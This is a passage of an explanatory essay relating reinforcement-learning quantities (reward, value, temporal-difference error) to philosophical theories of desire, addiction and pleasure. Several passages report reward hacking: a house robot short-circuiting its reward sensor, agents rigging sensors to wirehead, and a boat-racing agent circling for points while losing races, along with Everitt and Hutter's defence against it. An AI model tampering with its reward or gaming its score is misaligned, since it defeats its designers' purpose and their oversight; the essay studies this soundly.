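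The LessWrong post *Human preferences as RL critic values* makes a similar proposal about people and suggests that a dopamine-based critic is involved in everything they do. If that were right, the timing argument would be more secure for humans than for standard actors. According to the post, the results it cites are consistent with the idea but do not directly demonstrate it.

### A drug that keeps the error positive

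The two reward theories usually agree about well-trained agents, because learning brings *V* into line with *r*. To tell them apart, one needs a case in which expected reward stays higher than received reward. Addiction may be such a case. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), built a model of it on the assumption that dopamine carries the temporal-difference error. Cocaine raises dopamine levels chemically, so Redish supposed that it adds an amount D to the error which no change in the critic's estimates can cancel:

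δ = max(γ[r + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D)

The error is the larger of the two quantities in the outer brackets, so it can never fall below D. For ordinary rewards D is 0 and Redish uses the normal formula, which has no lower limit. The limit matters because if the drug only added D to the usual error, the critic would treat it as a slightly larger reward, *V* would rise by that amount, and learning would stop.

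The table compares juice with a drug in a simple case. Both give a reward of 1 and end the trial, there is no discounting, and the critic's learning rate is 0.5. For the drug, D is 0.025, the value Redish used in a simulation.

| Times received | δ with juice | V after juice | δ with drug | V after drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.025 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.025 | 2.18 |
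| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.025 | 13.43 |

For the first few doses, the drug is almost the same as juice. After that, each dose raises *V* by 0.0125, although the reward is still 1. Homer's expectation was also too high, but his disappointment produced a negative error that would have lowered it. The drug user's error stays positive, so the inflated expectation never falls.

Redish's agent chooses between actions according to the values of the states they lead to, so in this model *V* does influence choices at the time of action. In the simulations, agents with more experience of the drug were more likely to choose it over an ordinary reward. A larger alternative reward still drew them away, as vouchers and money sometimes do with human users. Raising the cost made agents choose both drug and ordinary rewards less often, but drug choices fell only about half as steeply.

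Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit, and tried a version in which each dose weakened the effect of dopamine by 1%. Values then stayed finite and the agents behaved much as before.

The evidence for the model is mixed. It predicts that experienced users will have one surge of dopamine at the cue and another at the drug, and researchers have found both in rats, though in different parts of the brain region involved. It also predicts that blocking will not occur with drugs, because the error at the drug is never zero. Redish's 2021 review reports that an early test did find blocking. In a later study, most rats showed blocking with both nicotine and food, but the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine showed it only with food. That fits the idea that the model describes a minority of users who become addicted. The model also predicts that rats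 will come to value a lever more when it starts giving them smaller doses of cocaine, but in another experiment they did not.

A further problem is that the error cannot fall below D, so the value of taking the drug would rise even if a severe punishment came immediately with the first dose. But *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* cites animal studies in which drug-seeking became insensitive to harmful consequences only after prolonged use. *Disordered gambling* also points out that the model seems to imply that only drugs can cause addiction, which makes compulsive gambling hard to explain.

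Some "addicted" agents fit both reward theories. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained Q-learning agents to play the video game Snake with an added "drug" fruit. In one version, the fruit gave six times the reward of an ordinary seed but lengthened the snake by eight cells instead of one, making survival harder. Agents trained with rewarding drug fruit earned lower scores than agents for which the fruit was worthless. They also ate slightly more fruit than seeds, though the difference was not significant. The drug in this game is a larger reward, which an agent can learn to predict correctly. On either theory, the agent can count as wanting a fruit more than a seed, even though eating the fruit harms its prospects.

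### What the addict wants, and who is to blame

In Redish's model, the two theories imply different strengths of desire for the drug. On the original theory, the desire's strength equals the contribution that a representation of the drug makes to the learning signal, and this contribution is always 1. The extra amount D doesn't count, because the drug produces it chemically whether or not the brain represents the drug. Noggle (2016), in *Addiction, Compulsion, and Persistent Temptation*, attributes to Schroeder the view that bypassing the normal system in this way creates motivation that is not desire. On the revised theory, the desire's strength is given by *V*, so after 1,000 doses the desire is more than thirteen times as strong as on the original theory.

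Arpaly and Schroeder use their answer to argue that addicts are less blameworthy. They think people deserve blame for actions that come from ill will or a lack of good will, and that good and ill will consist in intrinsic desires. If a father misses his daughter's school concert to take a drug, and the drug's pull on him is much stronger than his desire for it, his absence is weaker evidence that he cares little for her than it would be if he had wanted the drug that much. On the revised theory, the father did want the drug that much, so this reason for blaming him less is gone, though Pober allows that there may be others.

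Both sides rely on the claim that addiction inflates expected reward but does not change received reward. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, the neuroscientists whose data Pober cites, do not describe their findings in those terms, and Pober acknowledges translating them. They take dopamine to amplify "wanting" directly. In *The Science and Moral Psychology of Addiction*, Gibson (2024) infers that, if they are right, drug use creates lasting dispositions to desire the drug, which cues can trigger even when the person does not expect to like it. This is consistent with Pober's claim that the extra motivation is desire, but not with the idea that desire is an expectation of reward.

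Arpaly and Schroeder's argument also seems to excuse too much. Suppose Homer had stolen the Milky Way. He expected too much reward from it, so his motivation to take it was stronger than his desire for it, as the original theory defines desire. Yet it would be strange to blame him less because the bar disappointed him. Schroeder could reply that Homer's reward system was working normally and the addict's is not. But then much of the excuse comes from the malfunction, which a defender of the revised theory could also cite.

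Noggle suggests a ground for leniency that does not depend on which theory is right. When people notice that they are about to do something disastrous, such as lighting a match to look into a petrol tank, the urge normally vanishes without effort. Some addicts' urges do not vanish this way, and they become harder to resist the longer they last. An addict can usually resist while a police officer is nearby, so the urges are not irresistible at every moment. In studies of pilots and doctors who would lose their jobs if they failed a drug test, 80 to 90% abstained, but the rest did not, despite all they had invested in their careers.

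Redish's drug would also affect a standard actor-critic agent, but differently. Even after the agent had learned to predict the ordinary part of the reward, each dose would produce an error of 0.025, and with β at 0.5 the actor's preference for taking the drug would rise by 0.0125 each time. *V* would rise too, but the agent would not use it to choose actions. The growing motivation would be in the actor, which neither Arpaly and Schroeder nor Pober identifies with desire.

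## The view that reward signals teach desires but are not desires

Both reward theories locate desire in the machinery that produces the learning signal. Arpaly and Schroeder place it in whatever makes an outcome a reward, and Pober in the expectation of reward. Other writers hold that reward only teaches a creature what to want, much as its senses teach it what to believe. In the May symposium talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) defends a view of this kind and calls it evidentialism.

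De Font-Reaulx uses "reward signal" as computer scientists do, to mean *r*. On the evidentialist view, *r* is evidence about what is worth having. This evidence prompts a correction, the error δ, to an estimate on which the creature's desires depend.

### Two jobs for one number

In a standard reinforcement learning agent, *r* is a term in δ, so it changes the agent's estimates, and it is also what the agent has to maximise over the long run. Richard Sutton generalised this second role into the reward hypothesis in 2004. Taha describes it in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* as the principle that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives.

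De Font-Reaulx asks what in a person could both teach desires and be what the person aims at. It should be simple enough to be innate, but also recognisable as what people are trying to achieve.

One answer, nativism, is that reward in people consists of innate signals triggered by a few kinds of stimulus, such as high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. A twenty-dollar bill triggers no such signal, but people learn to value it because it predicts things that do. These signals are well suited to teaching desires. But if people also aim at the signals themselves, then scientists pursue science, and people love each other, only as a means to more signals. Philosophers have long made the same objection to psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure. Nativism also implies that the best life would be spent pressing a button that kept the signal at its maximum,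 which AI researchers call *wireheading*. People do behave a little like this when they scroll compulsively through bad news, but they tend to see it as a malfunction, and on reflection they can resist it.

The other answer is the goal-based view, on which reward is the achievement of goals that a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. This view fits the second role much better, but it has trouble explaining where the goals come from. The natural explanation is that people learn them, but on this view learning already requires a goal as its target. Proving a theorem also seems too sophisticated to play the role that calories play in training a mouse.

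The objections to nativism work only if reward signals are what people aim at, not if the signals just teach people what to aim at. A defender of the goal-based view could stop the regress by allowing some innate goals, but would still have to explain what teaches the later ones, and innate signals are the obvious candidate. So nativism is plausible as an account of what teaches desires, and the goal-based view is plausible as an account of what people desire.

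The regress is also a problem for the original reward theory when applied to an actor-critic agent. On that theory, the agent's intrinsic desire for juice is the fixed rule that rewards juice. Learning never changes that rule, so the agent could not learn to want anything new for its own sake.

### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx holds that reward signals teach the mind, but that the mind aims at a hidden quantity, *basic value*, which it can only estimate. Basic value replaces *r* as the quantity whose long-run total the value function estimates, and is not the same as the value of a state in the reinforcement learning sense.

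This view draws on an analogy with perception. Light from a tree produces a pattern on the retina, which leads the brain to represent the tree as a certain distance away. That representation is about the tree's distance, not about the retina. Likewise, a reward signal from a meal changes how much a person wants such meals without making the signal the thing they want. De Font-Reaulx's dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, calls the capacity that supplies such signals "conaception" and says it stands to desire as perception stands to belief. On this account, a rational agent doesn't decide how valuable an option is, just as it doesn't decide how heavy the option is.

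This removes the regress, because the estimates change but the target never does. It also allows other kinds of evidence to change the estimates. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without having tasted anything. The simple critic in the juice example could not do this, since it revises its estimate for a state only after passing through that state.

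The LessWrong post *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* illustrates a similar view with escamoles, a Mexican dish. Someone tastes them, enjoys them and comes to value them. The person then learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgust and values them less. Later the person reflects that the thought of eating any insect disgusts people, decides that the disgust is weak evidence about escamoles in particular, and values them somewhat more again. Lorell compares this to learning that the sprinklers were on last night, which makes a wet pavement weaker evidence of rain.

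Suppose a person starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that escamoles are worth eating, and disgust is nine times as likely if they aren't as if they are. Feeling disgust lowers the probability to 10%. If the person then learns that the disgust would have occurred either way, the probability returns to 50%.

This view requires minds to have estimates of value that steer behaviour. De Font-Reaulx thinks several lines of evidence support this, but some researchers doubt that brains put options on a single scale of value by default. If they are right, reward signals may have no such estimates to correct.

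### The formal model

In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value *u* of each step, which can depend on the state, the action and the next state. The agent never sees θ. After each step it receives an observation *o*, whose probability depends on θ and on what happened.

One way to learn is to give every hypothesis about θ a probability, update the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation, and average the hypotheses' values. If the true θ is among the hypotheses and the evidence is not systematically misleading, the estimates converge on the true values.

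An agent can also manage without any of this. It can put the observation where the reward used to be:

δ = o + γV(s′) − V(s)

The critic's estimates still converge on the true long-run totals of basic value, provided that the observation is right on average:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u(s, a, s′)

The result assumes that the critic stores a separate estimate for each state. Individual observations can be wrong because opposite errors cancel out, but if the signal is wrong on average, the critic's estimates will be wrong too. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a creature for which healthy eating has basic value but whose signal responds to sugar.

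The table shows both cases. Juice has a basic value of 1 and ends the trial. The learning rate is 1/n on the nth trial, so each estimate is the average of the observations so far.

| Trial | Noisy signal | Estimate | Biased signal | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |

From the second trial on, the errors are the same in both cases: −1, then −0.5, then about 0.67. So the agent cannot detect from these errors that one of its signals is three times too high on average.

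Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a more general result. In their example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads 1, the maximum. Suppose the sensor reads 0.6 when the robot bakes a cake. The true rewards might be 0 for the shower and 0.6 for the cake, or equally 1 and 0.4. The sensor readings fit both possibilities, and because each activity's two possible rewards add up to 1, any gain for the robot under one possibility is an equal loss under the other. Without some assumption about how the readings relate to the true rewards, the robot cannot learn which possibility is right, however much experience it has.

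People have evidence besides reward signals, such as calorie labels, and Everitt and colleagues found that richer data can sometimes overcome systematic errors in a sensor. But a reward signal can teach a creature about basic value only if the creature already treats the signal and value as connected in the right way. De Font-Reaulx suggests that evolution has plausibly tuned human minds to interpret these signals in ways that steer people towards what is good for them. The signals could still mislead people about foods that were rare when that tuning took place.

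### Would an evidentialist agent press the button?

De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational evidentialist agent would not wirehead, because stimulating its own reward signal would create misleading evidence. People can discount an optical illusion once they know what causes it, and such an agent could likewise discount a reward signal it knew came from a button.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that uses its reward to infer an unknown utility function, a rule for how good each state of the world is. A chess-playing agent of this kind would treat a reward of 1 as evidence that it had reached a winning position. The paper shows formally that if the agent takes every reward at face value, the utility it infers for a state always equals the reward it observes there. It then ranks its options exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser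 does, and has the same incentive to rig its sensor to output a reward of 1.

To remove the incentive, Everitt and Hutter had to add a constraint. The agent may take an action only if the rewards it predicts from its sensor match the rewards it would expect given its beliefs about utility. It can predict that a rigged sensor will almost always report victory, but its beliefs about chess don't make it that confident that the position is won, so the constraint rules out rigging the sensor.

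An agent therefore has to know something about how its signals arise before it can discount the false ones. The simple agent in the formal model lacks this knowledge. If pressing a button produced an observation of 10, the critic would raise its estimate for pressing the button, as it would for any other action with that result. So evidentialism can explain why reflective people resist the button, but ordinary temporal-difference learning does not make an agent resist it.

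### Desires that a simple process corrects

The AI safety writer Steven Byrnes also separates what a learner wants from what trains it, but without a hidden quantity. He imagines an agent that begins with no desires and a demon that can edit them. The demon sees the reward and how fulfilled the agent considers its desires to be. If the agent gives some outcome 10 points of desire and the outcome brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire. The demon knows nothing about the world or what the desires mean, so it uses crude rules, such as changing the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

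The demon stands for the part of a learning algorithm that compares predicted with actual reward. The desires stand for the learned estimates, which attach to things in the agent's model of the world, such as food or friendship. Together, the agent and the demon maximise reward, but the agent taken alone wants the things in its model. It would want the reward signal only if its model included that signal and the demon credited it. Byrnes expects that this desire would usually be one among many, just as people want to feel good but also care about other things.

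This view gives nativists an answer to both objections. Innate signals could produce a parent's love without that love being a desire for the signals. The view also predicts some disorder, because crude edits can leave someone finding a plan attractive when they think of it one way and unattractive when they think of it another.

Byrnes has in mind agents that plan with a model of the world. *Reward Function Design* notes that when actor-critic agents make complex plans, they generally consult the learned critic rather than the true reward function. The actor in a standard actor-critic agent makes no such plans, so Byrnes's account does not show that the critic's estimates in that agent are desires.

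### Desires that learn

Byrnes's demon is separate from the desires it edits, whereas Peter Railton, in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection *The Nature of Desire*, makes the capacity for correction part of desire itself. On his account, to desire something is to have a favourable feeling towards the thought of it. That feeling produces an expectation that the thing will be satisfying or beneficial and a matching motivation to bring it about. It is also disposed to grow or shrink depending on whether experience meets the expectation. Belief has the same structure, with confidence in place of favour, so someone whose watch becomes unreliable in the tropics comes to trust it less there.

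Railton's main example is a lawyer who makes partner ahead of schedule and finds that this isn't the life she wants. The usual explanation is that only her beliefs have changed, since she always wanted a satisfying life and has now learned that a partnership won't give her one. Railton replies with David Hume's observation that people can be fully convinced that a distant good is greater and still be moved more by a nearer one. If a desire can remain out of proportion even when the belief is correct, then desires need to be corrected separately from beliefs.

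Railton's account also suggests an answer to the problem Pober faced about direction of fit. On this account, a desire has two parts: a favourable feeling, which can match or fail to match how good the desired thing is, and a motivation, which is directed at changing the world. The same desire can therefore have both directions of fit. Railton supports the division with cases in which one part occurs without the other, such as addicts who crave a drug that no longer gives them euphoria.

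Railton also cites an experiment in which dogs still strongly wanted to eat while a feeding tube kept their stomachs full. This is some evidence against Schroeder's claim that an animal wants food only as a means to a steady internal state, but some of the dogs' internal quantities may not have been at their normal levels even with full stomachs.

The blog post *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), which responds to an earlier paper by Railton, objects that desires of this kind look merely instrumental. Someone who wants an exotic fruit because they expect a new and pleasant taste may really want the taste, in which case any other source of it would do as well.

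The post also describes a way to avoid this problem. A desire can depend on an expectation without being a desire for what is expected. Someone who gets a headache whenever they eat ice cream may come to dislike it, and may still dislike it after learning how to avoid the headaches. In that case, the headaches caused the dislike, but the person now dislikes ice cream for its own sake. Similarly, a reward could cause a desire for juice without being the thing desired.

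This differs from Schroeder's test for intrinsic desire, which is whether the object could keep producing a learning signal on its own. De Font-Reaulx goes further and abandons the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental, holding that nothing has purely intrinsic or purely instrumental value and that all motivation tracks expected basic value. Railton keeps the distinction and claims only to have shown that learning is possible in central cases of desire.

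### What the error corrects in an actor-critic agent

On all three accounts, δ is not a desire. Someone who expects one more stair in the dark and steps onto flat floor gets a jolt. The jolt corrects a belief about the stairs but is not itself a belief. In the same way, δ corrects the critic's estimate *V*.

The accounts differ over the purpose of correcting *V*. De Font-Reaulx would say that the correction brings *V* closer to the true total of basic value, and Byrnes would say that it brings a desire into line with reward. For Railton, *V* is at most the expectation, which is one part of a desire, and the disposition to respond to δ is another part. A trained critic that could no longer learn might still have desires in Byrnes's sense, but it would not meet Railton's definition.

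None of this makes *V* a desire in a standard actor-critic agent, because the actor's preferences, not *V*, determine how the agent acts. Those preferences are not estimates of anything. Adding 100 to the preference for every action in a state would leave the probabilities of those actions unchanged, so no particular level of preference is the accurate one. δ can therefore strengthen or weaken a preference but cannot make it more accurate. A standard actor-critic agent thus keeps the estimates that can be right or wrong separate from the preferences that produce action. A Q-learning agent fits the analogy with belief better, because its estimates can be right or wrong and also produce action.

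### Evidence of what?

De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and denies that this definition commits anyone to objective values. For example, we can explain the actions of someone who aims at holiness even if nothing in the world is holy.

Kurt could refuse a pill that made everything feel holy because he would regard the feeling as misleading. But the proof that estimates converge assumes there is a true θ for them to converge on. If nothing is holy, Kurt's estimates have no true values to converge on, however much experience he has. Peter Carruthers offers a more definite answer for animals in *Pleasure and Desire*. He argues that pleasure carries information about what is adaptive, so it can be correct or incorrect even though the animal has no concept of adaptive value.

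In an ordinary artificial agent, reward is the target by definition, which is close to Chandra Sripada's claim that an agent's reward function fixes its aims. De Font-Reaulx treats such an agent as a special case of the formal model, in which the observation and the basic value are the same number. The signal can't mislead the agent in this case, but only because it is the very value it gives evidence of.

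When rewards are random, the signal can also be evidence of the average reward, but that average is still a fact about rewards. *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the same step can bring different rewards on different occasions. If a machine pays 0 or 2 with equal chances, each payment is evidence about the average, which is 1. An agent that rigged the machine to pay 10 every time would really have raised the average, so the payments would not be misleading evidence of it.

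The designer's purpose is a better candidate. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets, earning a high score but losing every race. The designers wanted it to win, so for them the score was poor evidence of success. But nothing in a standard agent represents that purpose. Its critic predicts future scores, and if circling keeps earning the predicted score, those predictions are correct.

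The learning rule does the same arithmetic whether one calls the incoming number a reward or an observation, so the rule alone cannot show which description is right. The distinction would matter for an agent that had other evidence about the same quantity and could disregard the number. If such an agent were told that a button acts directly on its sensor, it could lower its estimate for pressing the button without trying it. A standard actor-critic agent would have to press the button to update its estimate, and the high reading would then make the agent more likely to press it again.

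## The view that the error corresponds to pleasure

Several writers have proposed that the temporal-difference error δ corresponds to pleasure or displeasure rather than to wanting. A positive error would correspond to feeling good about how things are going, and a negative error to feeling bad about it. For example, someone who expects to have failed an exam and finds that they passed corrects their expectation and also feels pleased, and the lower their hopes were, the more pleased they feel.

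### Happiness defined as the error

*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) defines an agent's happiness at each step as the temporal-difference error, δ, calculated from the agent's own value estimates. Daswani and Leike set aside the question of whether an agent experiences anything. They wanted a measure that would remain valid if the rewards were rescaled, depend only on information the agent has, allow comparisons between agents, and match data on human happiness.

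Reward itself fails the test of rescaling because, in a task that never ends, adding 10 to every reward doesn't change which actions are best, yet it would make an agent whose happiness was its reward much happier. The error eventually returns to what it was before the change. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, every value the critic learns eventually rises by 100, so the net change in the error is 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = 0. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the error by 10 but doesn't change its sign. Daswani and Leike therefore accept that the sign of the error can show whether an agent is happy, but not that its size can show which of two agents is happier.

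The error can be divided into two parts. The *payout* is the reward received minus the reward expected, and the *good news* is the change in how much reward the agent expects later. In the juice example, the error at the first juice is all payout. After training, the error at the light is all good news, since no reward comes with the light.

Their own example is Mary, who is on a plane when an attendant hands her an unexpected free drink. As she starts it, she hears that the engines have failed. Suppose the drink is worth 1 and her estimate of future reward falls from 100 to 10. With γ at 0.9, the news contributes 0.9 × (10 − 100) = −81, and adding 1 for the drink gives an error of −80. Mary gets some pleasure from the drink but is very unhappy overall.

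An error can be positive because the agent was lucky or because it expected too little. Learning corrects the low expectations, and luck evens out. Daswani and Leike therefore prove that an agent with perfect predictions is on average neither happy nor unhappy, however much reward its environment provides. They compare this to studies of lottery winners, accident victims and others, most of which found that people drift back to their usual level of happiness. Their definition of happiness doesn't explain why that usual level differs from person to person.

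### Enjoying what one expects

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, holds that pleasure corresponds to the reward *r*, not to δ. A meal that is exactly as good as expected produces no error but still tastes good. Once Schultz's monkeys had learned their task, their dopamine neurons fired at the light, but the main pleasure of a reward comes from consuming it. Tomasik suggests that people may have come to link dopamine with pleasure because an unexpectedly large reward also produces a large error. Neuroscientists distinguish liking, wanting and learning, and Tomasik tentatively matches liking to *r*, learning to δ, and wanting to the agent's inclinations to act. In a standard actor-critic agent, those inclinations would be the actor's preferences.

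Daswani and Leike agree about the meal, since they too equate pleasure with reward and reserve the error for happiness. Neither the error nor the reward can cover both, because the error is 0 during the enjoyment of fully expected juice and the reward is 0 when the sight of the light lifts the mood. But equating pleasure with *r* brings back the problem of rescaling, since adding 10 to every reward would give the agent constant pleasure without changing its choices.

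### What people report

Much of the human evidence comes from a gambling game that Robb Rutledge and colleagues used in 2014. Players repeatedly choose between a sure number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and every two or three rounds they rate how happy they are at that moment. According to Rutledge Lab's *An equation to predict happiness*, when people played in a brain scanner, activity in the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, predicted changes in their ratings. The team then replicated its results in 18,420 people who played on a phone. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a preregistered study from 2021 that mostly confirmed the findings.

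Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, fitted a version of Rutledge's equation to four groups of players:

Happiness(t) = β₀ + Σⱼ gᵗ⁻ʲ (β₁CRⱼ + β₂EVⱼ + β₃RPEⱼ) + β₄t

The sum runs over the rounds *j* played so far. CR is the sure amount if the player took it, EV is the expected value of the gamble if the player chose that, and RPE is the gamble's outcome minus its expected value. The number g makes older rounds count less, and the last term allows for a slow drift in mood. The equation accounted on average for 64 to 69% of the variation in a player's ratings in three non-clinical groups, and for 47% in patients with depression and other affective disorders. In every group the errors carried more weight than the expected values. Errors affected the ratings less in people with more symptoms specific to depression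 and more in people with more symptoms specific to anxiety, though the link with anxiety was weaker and varied between groups.

These results suggest that happiness depends on sure amounts and expected values as well as errors. Someone who identifies happiness with the error could reply that a good gamble produces a positive error as soon as it appears, as the light does before the juice. Suppose a player who expects 5 points from each round sees an even gamble between 0 and 72 points, takes it and wins. The gamble is worth 36 points on average, so its appearance produces an error of 31, and the win produces another of 36. If happiness were the sum of recent errors, a point of expected value should raise it as much as a point of error at the outcome. But in Rutledge's scanner study, the weights were 0.35 for expected value and 0.8 for the error.

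Daswani and Leike tested their definition on the phone data. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with players' ratings, compared with 0.60 for Rutledge's equation and 0.59 for a model in which happiness is accumulated reward. They call this inconclusive. Players' expected winnings were close to zero, so the error was nearly the same as the reward.

A later experiment, reported in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), separated the possibilities better. In it, 75 people chose repeatedly between two cars, and in one version the better car won 80% of the time. The number of points at stake was unrelated to the chance of winning. If a player expects an 80% chance and the car wins, the surprise about winning is 0.2 whatever the prize, but the reward prediction error is 2 points for a prize of 10 and 10 points for a prize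 of 50. Happiness followed the surprise about winning and not the reward prediction error. This ties happiness to learning, since the chance of winning was what players had to learn, but it counts against the view that pleasure corresponds to δ, because δ grows with the size of the reward.

### Berg's identity claim

Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, claims that valence, the positive or negative quality of an experience, "just is goal-relative prediction error", rather than merely correlating with it. A learner has to know both how far an outcome missed its goal and in which direction. Berg argues that this signed evaluation has the same structure and effects as a good or bad feeling, so there is no reason to count them as two things. Scientists reasoned the same way when they concluded that heat is molecular motion. On this account, a thermostat feels nothing because it never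 learns, and an agent that has stopped learning feels nothing either.

It is doubtful whether a positive or negative error amounts to a pleasant or unpleasant feeling. When juice fails to arrive, the critic computes an error of −1 and lowers an estimate, and one can describe all of this in arithmetic without calling anything good or bad. Berg replies that a system which registers an outcome as bad for its goal, and learns to avoid it, already fits the description of having a negative feeling. But the dispute is about whether the outcome is bad for the system in a sense that involves feeling.

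Berg's valence isn't quite δ, either. Berg says that evaluation takes the form of δ in reinforcement learning, but also that an agent which expects a large penalty and receives it feels bad despite having almost no prediction error. If the critic predicted −10 and the penalty is −10, δ is 0. The bad feeling must then correspond to some other negative quantity, which can't be what drives learning, because an error of 0 changes nothing. This is hard to reconcile with Berg's statement that the feeling is the signal that drives learning.

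One experiment that Berg cites raises a similar problem. Researchers gave people the same painful heat and dose of a painkiller while changing what they expected. Positive expectations doubled the drug's benefit and negative ones abolished it. Expectation clearly affected feeling, but in the opposite direction from what δ would suggest. A higher expectation means subtracting more from the same outcome, so people who expected relief should have been more disappointed.

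### Schroeder's theory of pleasure

A reward theorist has reason to welcome the idea that δ corresponds to pleasure. In *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder pairs the reward theory of desire with a theory of pleasure. On this theory, to be pleased is to represent a net increase in desire satisfaction relative to gut-level expectations, and to be displeased is to represent a net decrease.

Each element of this theory corresponds to a part of an actor-critic agent. If the desire is the rule that rewards juice, then *r* represents its satisfaction, the critic's estimate is the expectation, and δ is the difference between the two. Schroeder's theory also allows for pleasure in other people's good fortune, since people have desires about others. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, for example, players' happiness correlated with both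 their own winnings and their partner's.

δ differs from pleasure as Schroeder describes it, because pleasure *represents* the change and so can be mistaken. A drug might make someone feel that things are going wonderfully when none of their desires is closer to satisfaction. A standard agent uses δ to update its critic and actor and then discards it, so it may have no further state that represents how well things are going. A designer could add one, such as a running average of recent errors that influences the rest of the agent. Berg cites a proposal by Eldar and colleagues that human mood is such an average.

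Tomasik's objection applies to Schroeder too, since on his view a fully expected meal should bring no pleasure. Schroeder could answer that gut-level expectations are rarely so exact. But the trained monkeys' dopamine neurons no longer responded to the juice, and it seems unlikely that the monkeys had stopped enjoying it.

### Adding a constant to every error

Thomas (2025), in *Qualia Optimization*, raises a difficulty for any view that reads an agent's feelings off the size of its errors. Thomas assumes for the sake of argument that AI agents have experiences and asks how a designer could improve them. If the quality of an agent's experience were the sum of its errors, the designer could add a constant *c* to every error and subtract it again wherever the agent uses the error:

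δ⁺ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) + c

V(s) ← V(s) + α(δ⁺ − c)

h(s, a) ← h(s, a) + β(δ⁺ − c)

With *c* at 10, the three errors on the first juice trial become 10, 10 and 11 instead of 0, 0 and 1. When the juice fails to come after training, the error is 9 instead of −1, so a disappointment would count as a pleasure. The agent still learns and acts exactly as it did before.

A computer stores a number as a pattern of bits, and slides for a 2026 talk by Thomas show one pattern that can be read as 164, −36 or 37, depending on the convention. An observer could adopt a convention on which every stored error is 10 higher, without altering the machine. On this view, the agent's feelings would then depend on how someone else chose to read its memory.

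One might object that the real error is r + γV(s′) − V(s), whatever number the program stores. Thomas answers that the same trick works on the critic's estimates. If the designer lowers every estimate by 100 and adds the 100 back whenever the agent uses an estimate, then with γ at 0.9 the expression for the error rises by 100 − 90 = 10, and the agent again learns exactly as before.

A better response is to define the zero point by the error's effect on the agent. In the altered agent, a stored value of 10 leaves the agent's dispositions unchanged, 11 strengthens them and 9 weakens them, so 10 functions as zero. Thomas partly adopts this approach by proposing to measure the reinforcement of behaviour, dividing the updated probability of the action just taken by its previous probability. If the agent has two equally likely actions and β is 0.5, an error of 1 gives a ratio of about 1.24 and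 an error of −1 gives about 0.76, whatever constant the program adds and removes.

But this measure of pleasure has odd results. If an action already has a probability of 0.99, the ratio of its new probability to its old one can't exceed about 1.01, however large the unexpected reward. Strawson's Weather Watchers, who delight in sunshine but cannot act, would have no behaviour to reinforce and so no pleasure. Thomas also finds it unclear how to define reinforcement for agents whose memory mixes their policy with their current beliefs about their surroundings.

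### Does the objection reach desire?

Arpaly and Schroeder define a reward by its role in learning, so the objection may not apply to desire. The table shows how Thomas's constant affects the trained juice agent when juice is due, with *c* = 10 and β = 0.5.

| | Original error | Error with 10 added | Change in the actor's preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice comes | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Juice does not come | −1 | 9 | −0.5 |
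| Difference | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Juice contributes 1 to the error in both versions, because the constant is there whether or not the juice comes, so the agent treats juice as a reward in both. Similarly, the revised theory survives because the light still produces a higher error than its absence would.

The strength of a desire is harder to measure. A programmer could multiply every error by 10 and divide it by 10 wherever the agent uses it, so that juice contributes 10 instead of 1. If that contribution is the strength of the desire, the desire would be ten times as strong, even though the agent would learn and act just as before. A reward theorist could instead measure strength by how much the agent's dispositions change. But that also depends on the learning rates, so doubling them would roughly double the strength of every desire. Comparing desires within a single agent is more reliable,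 because multiplying every error by 10 leaves the ratio between any two contributions unchanged.

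## Does dopamine carry a temporal-difference error?

Comparing animals to actor-critic agents assumes that dopamine carries roughly the signal that a critic computes. The 1997 recordings support this assumption, but they show only that dopamine firing resembles δ in a simple task, where a different signal might have looked the same. Later experiments have tested whether the brain performs the subtraction in δ and whether dopamine still follows δ in more complicated tasks.

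### A circuit that subtracts

Between rewards, *r* is 0 and the error δ reduces to γV(s′) − V(s), which is close to the rate at which value is changing (its derivative). A dopamine signal that carries δ should jump when value rises, drop when value falls, and stay near baseline while value stays high, whereas a signal that carried value itself would stay high.

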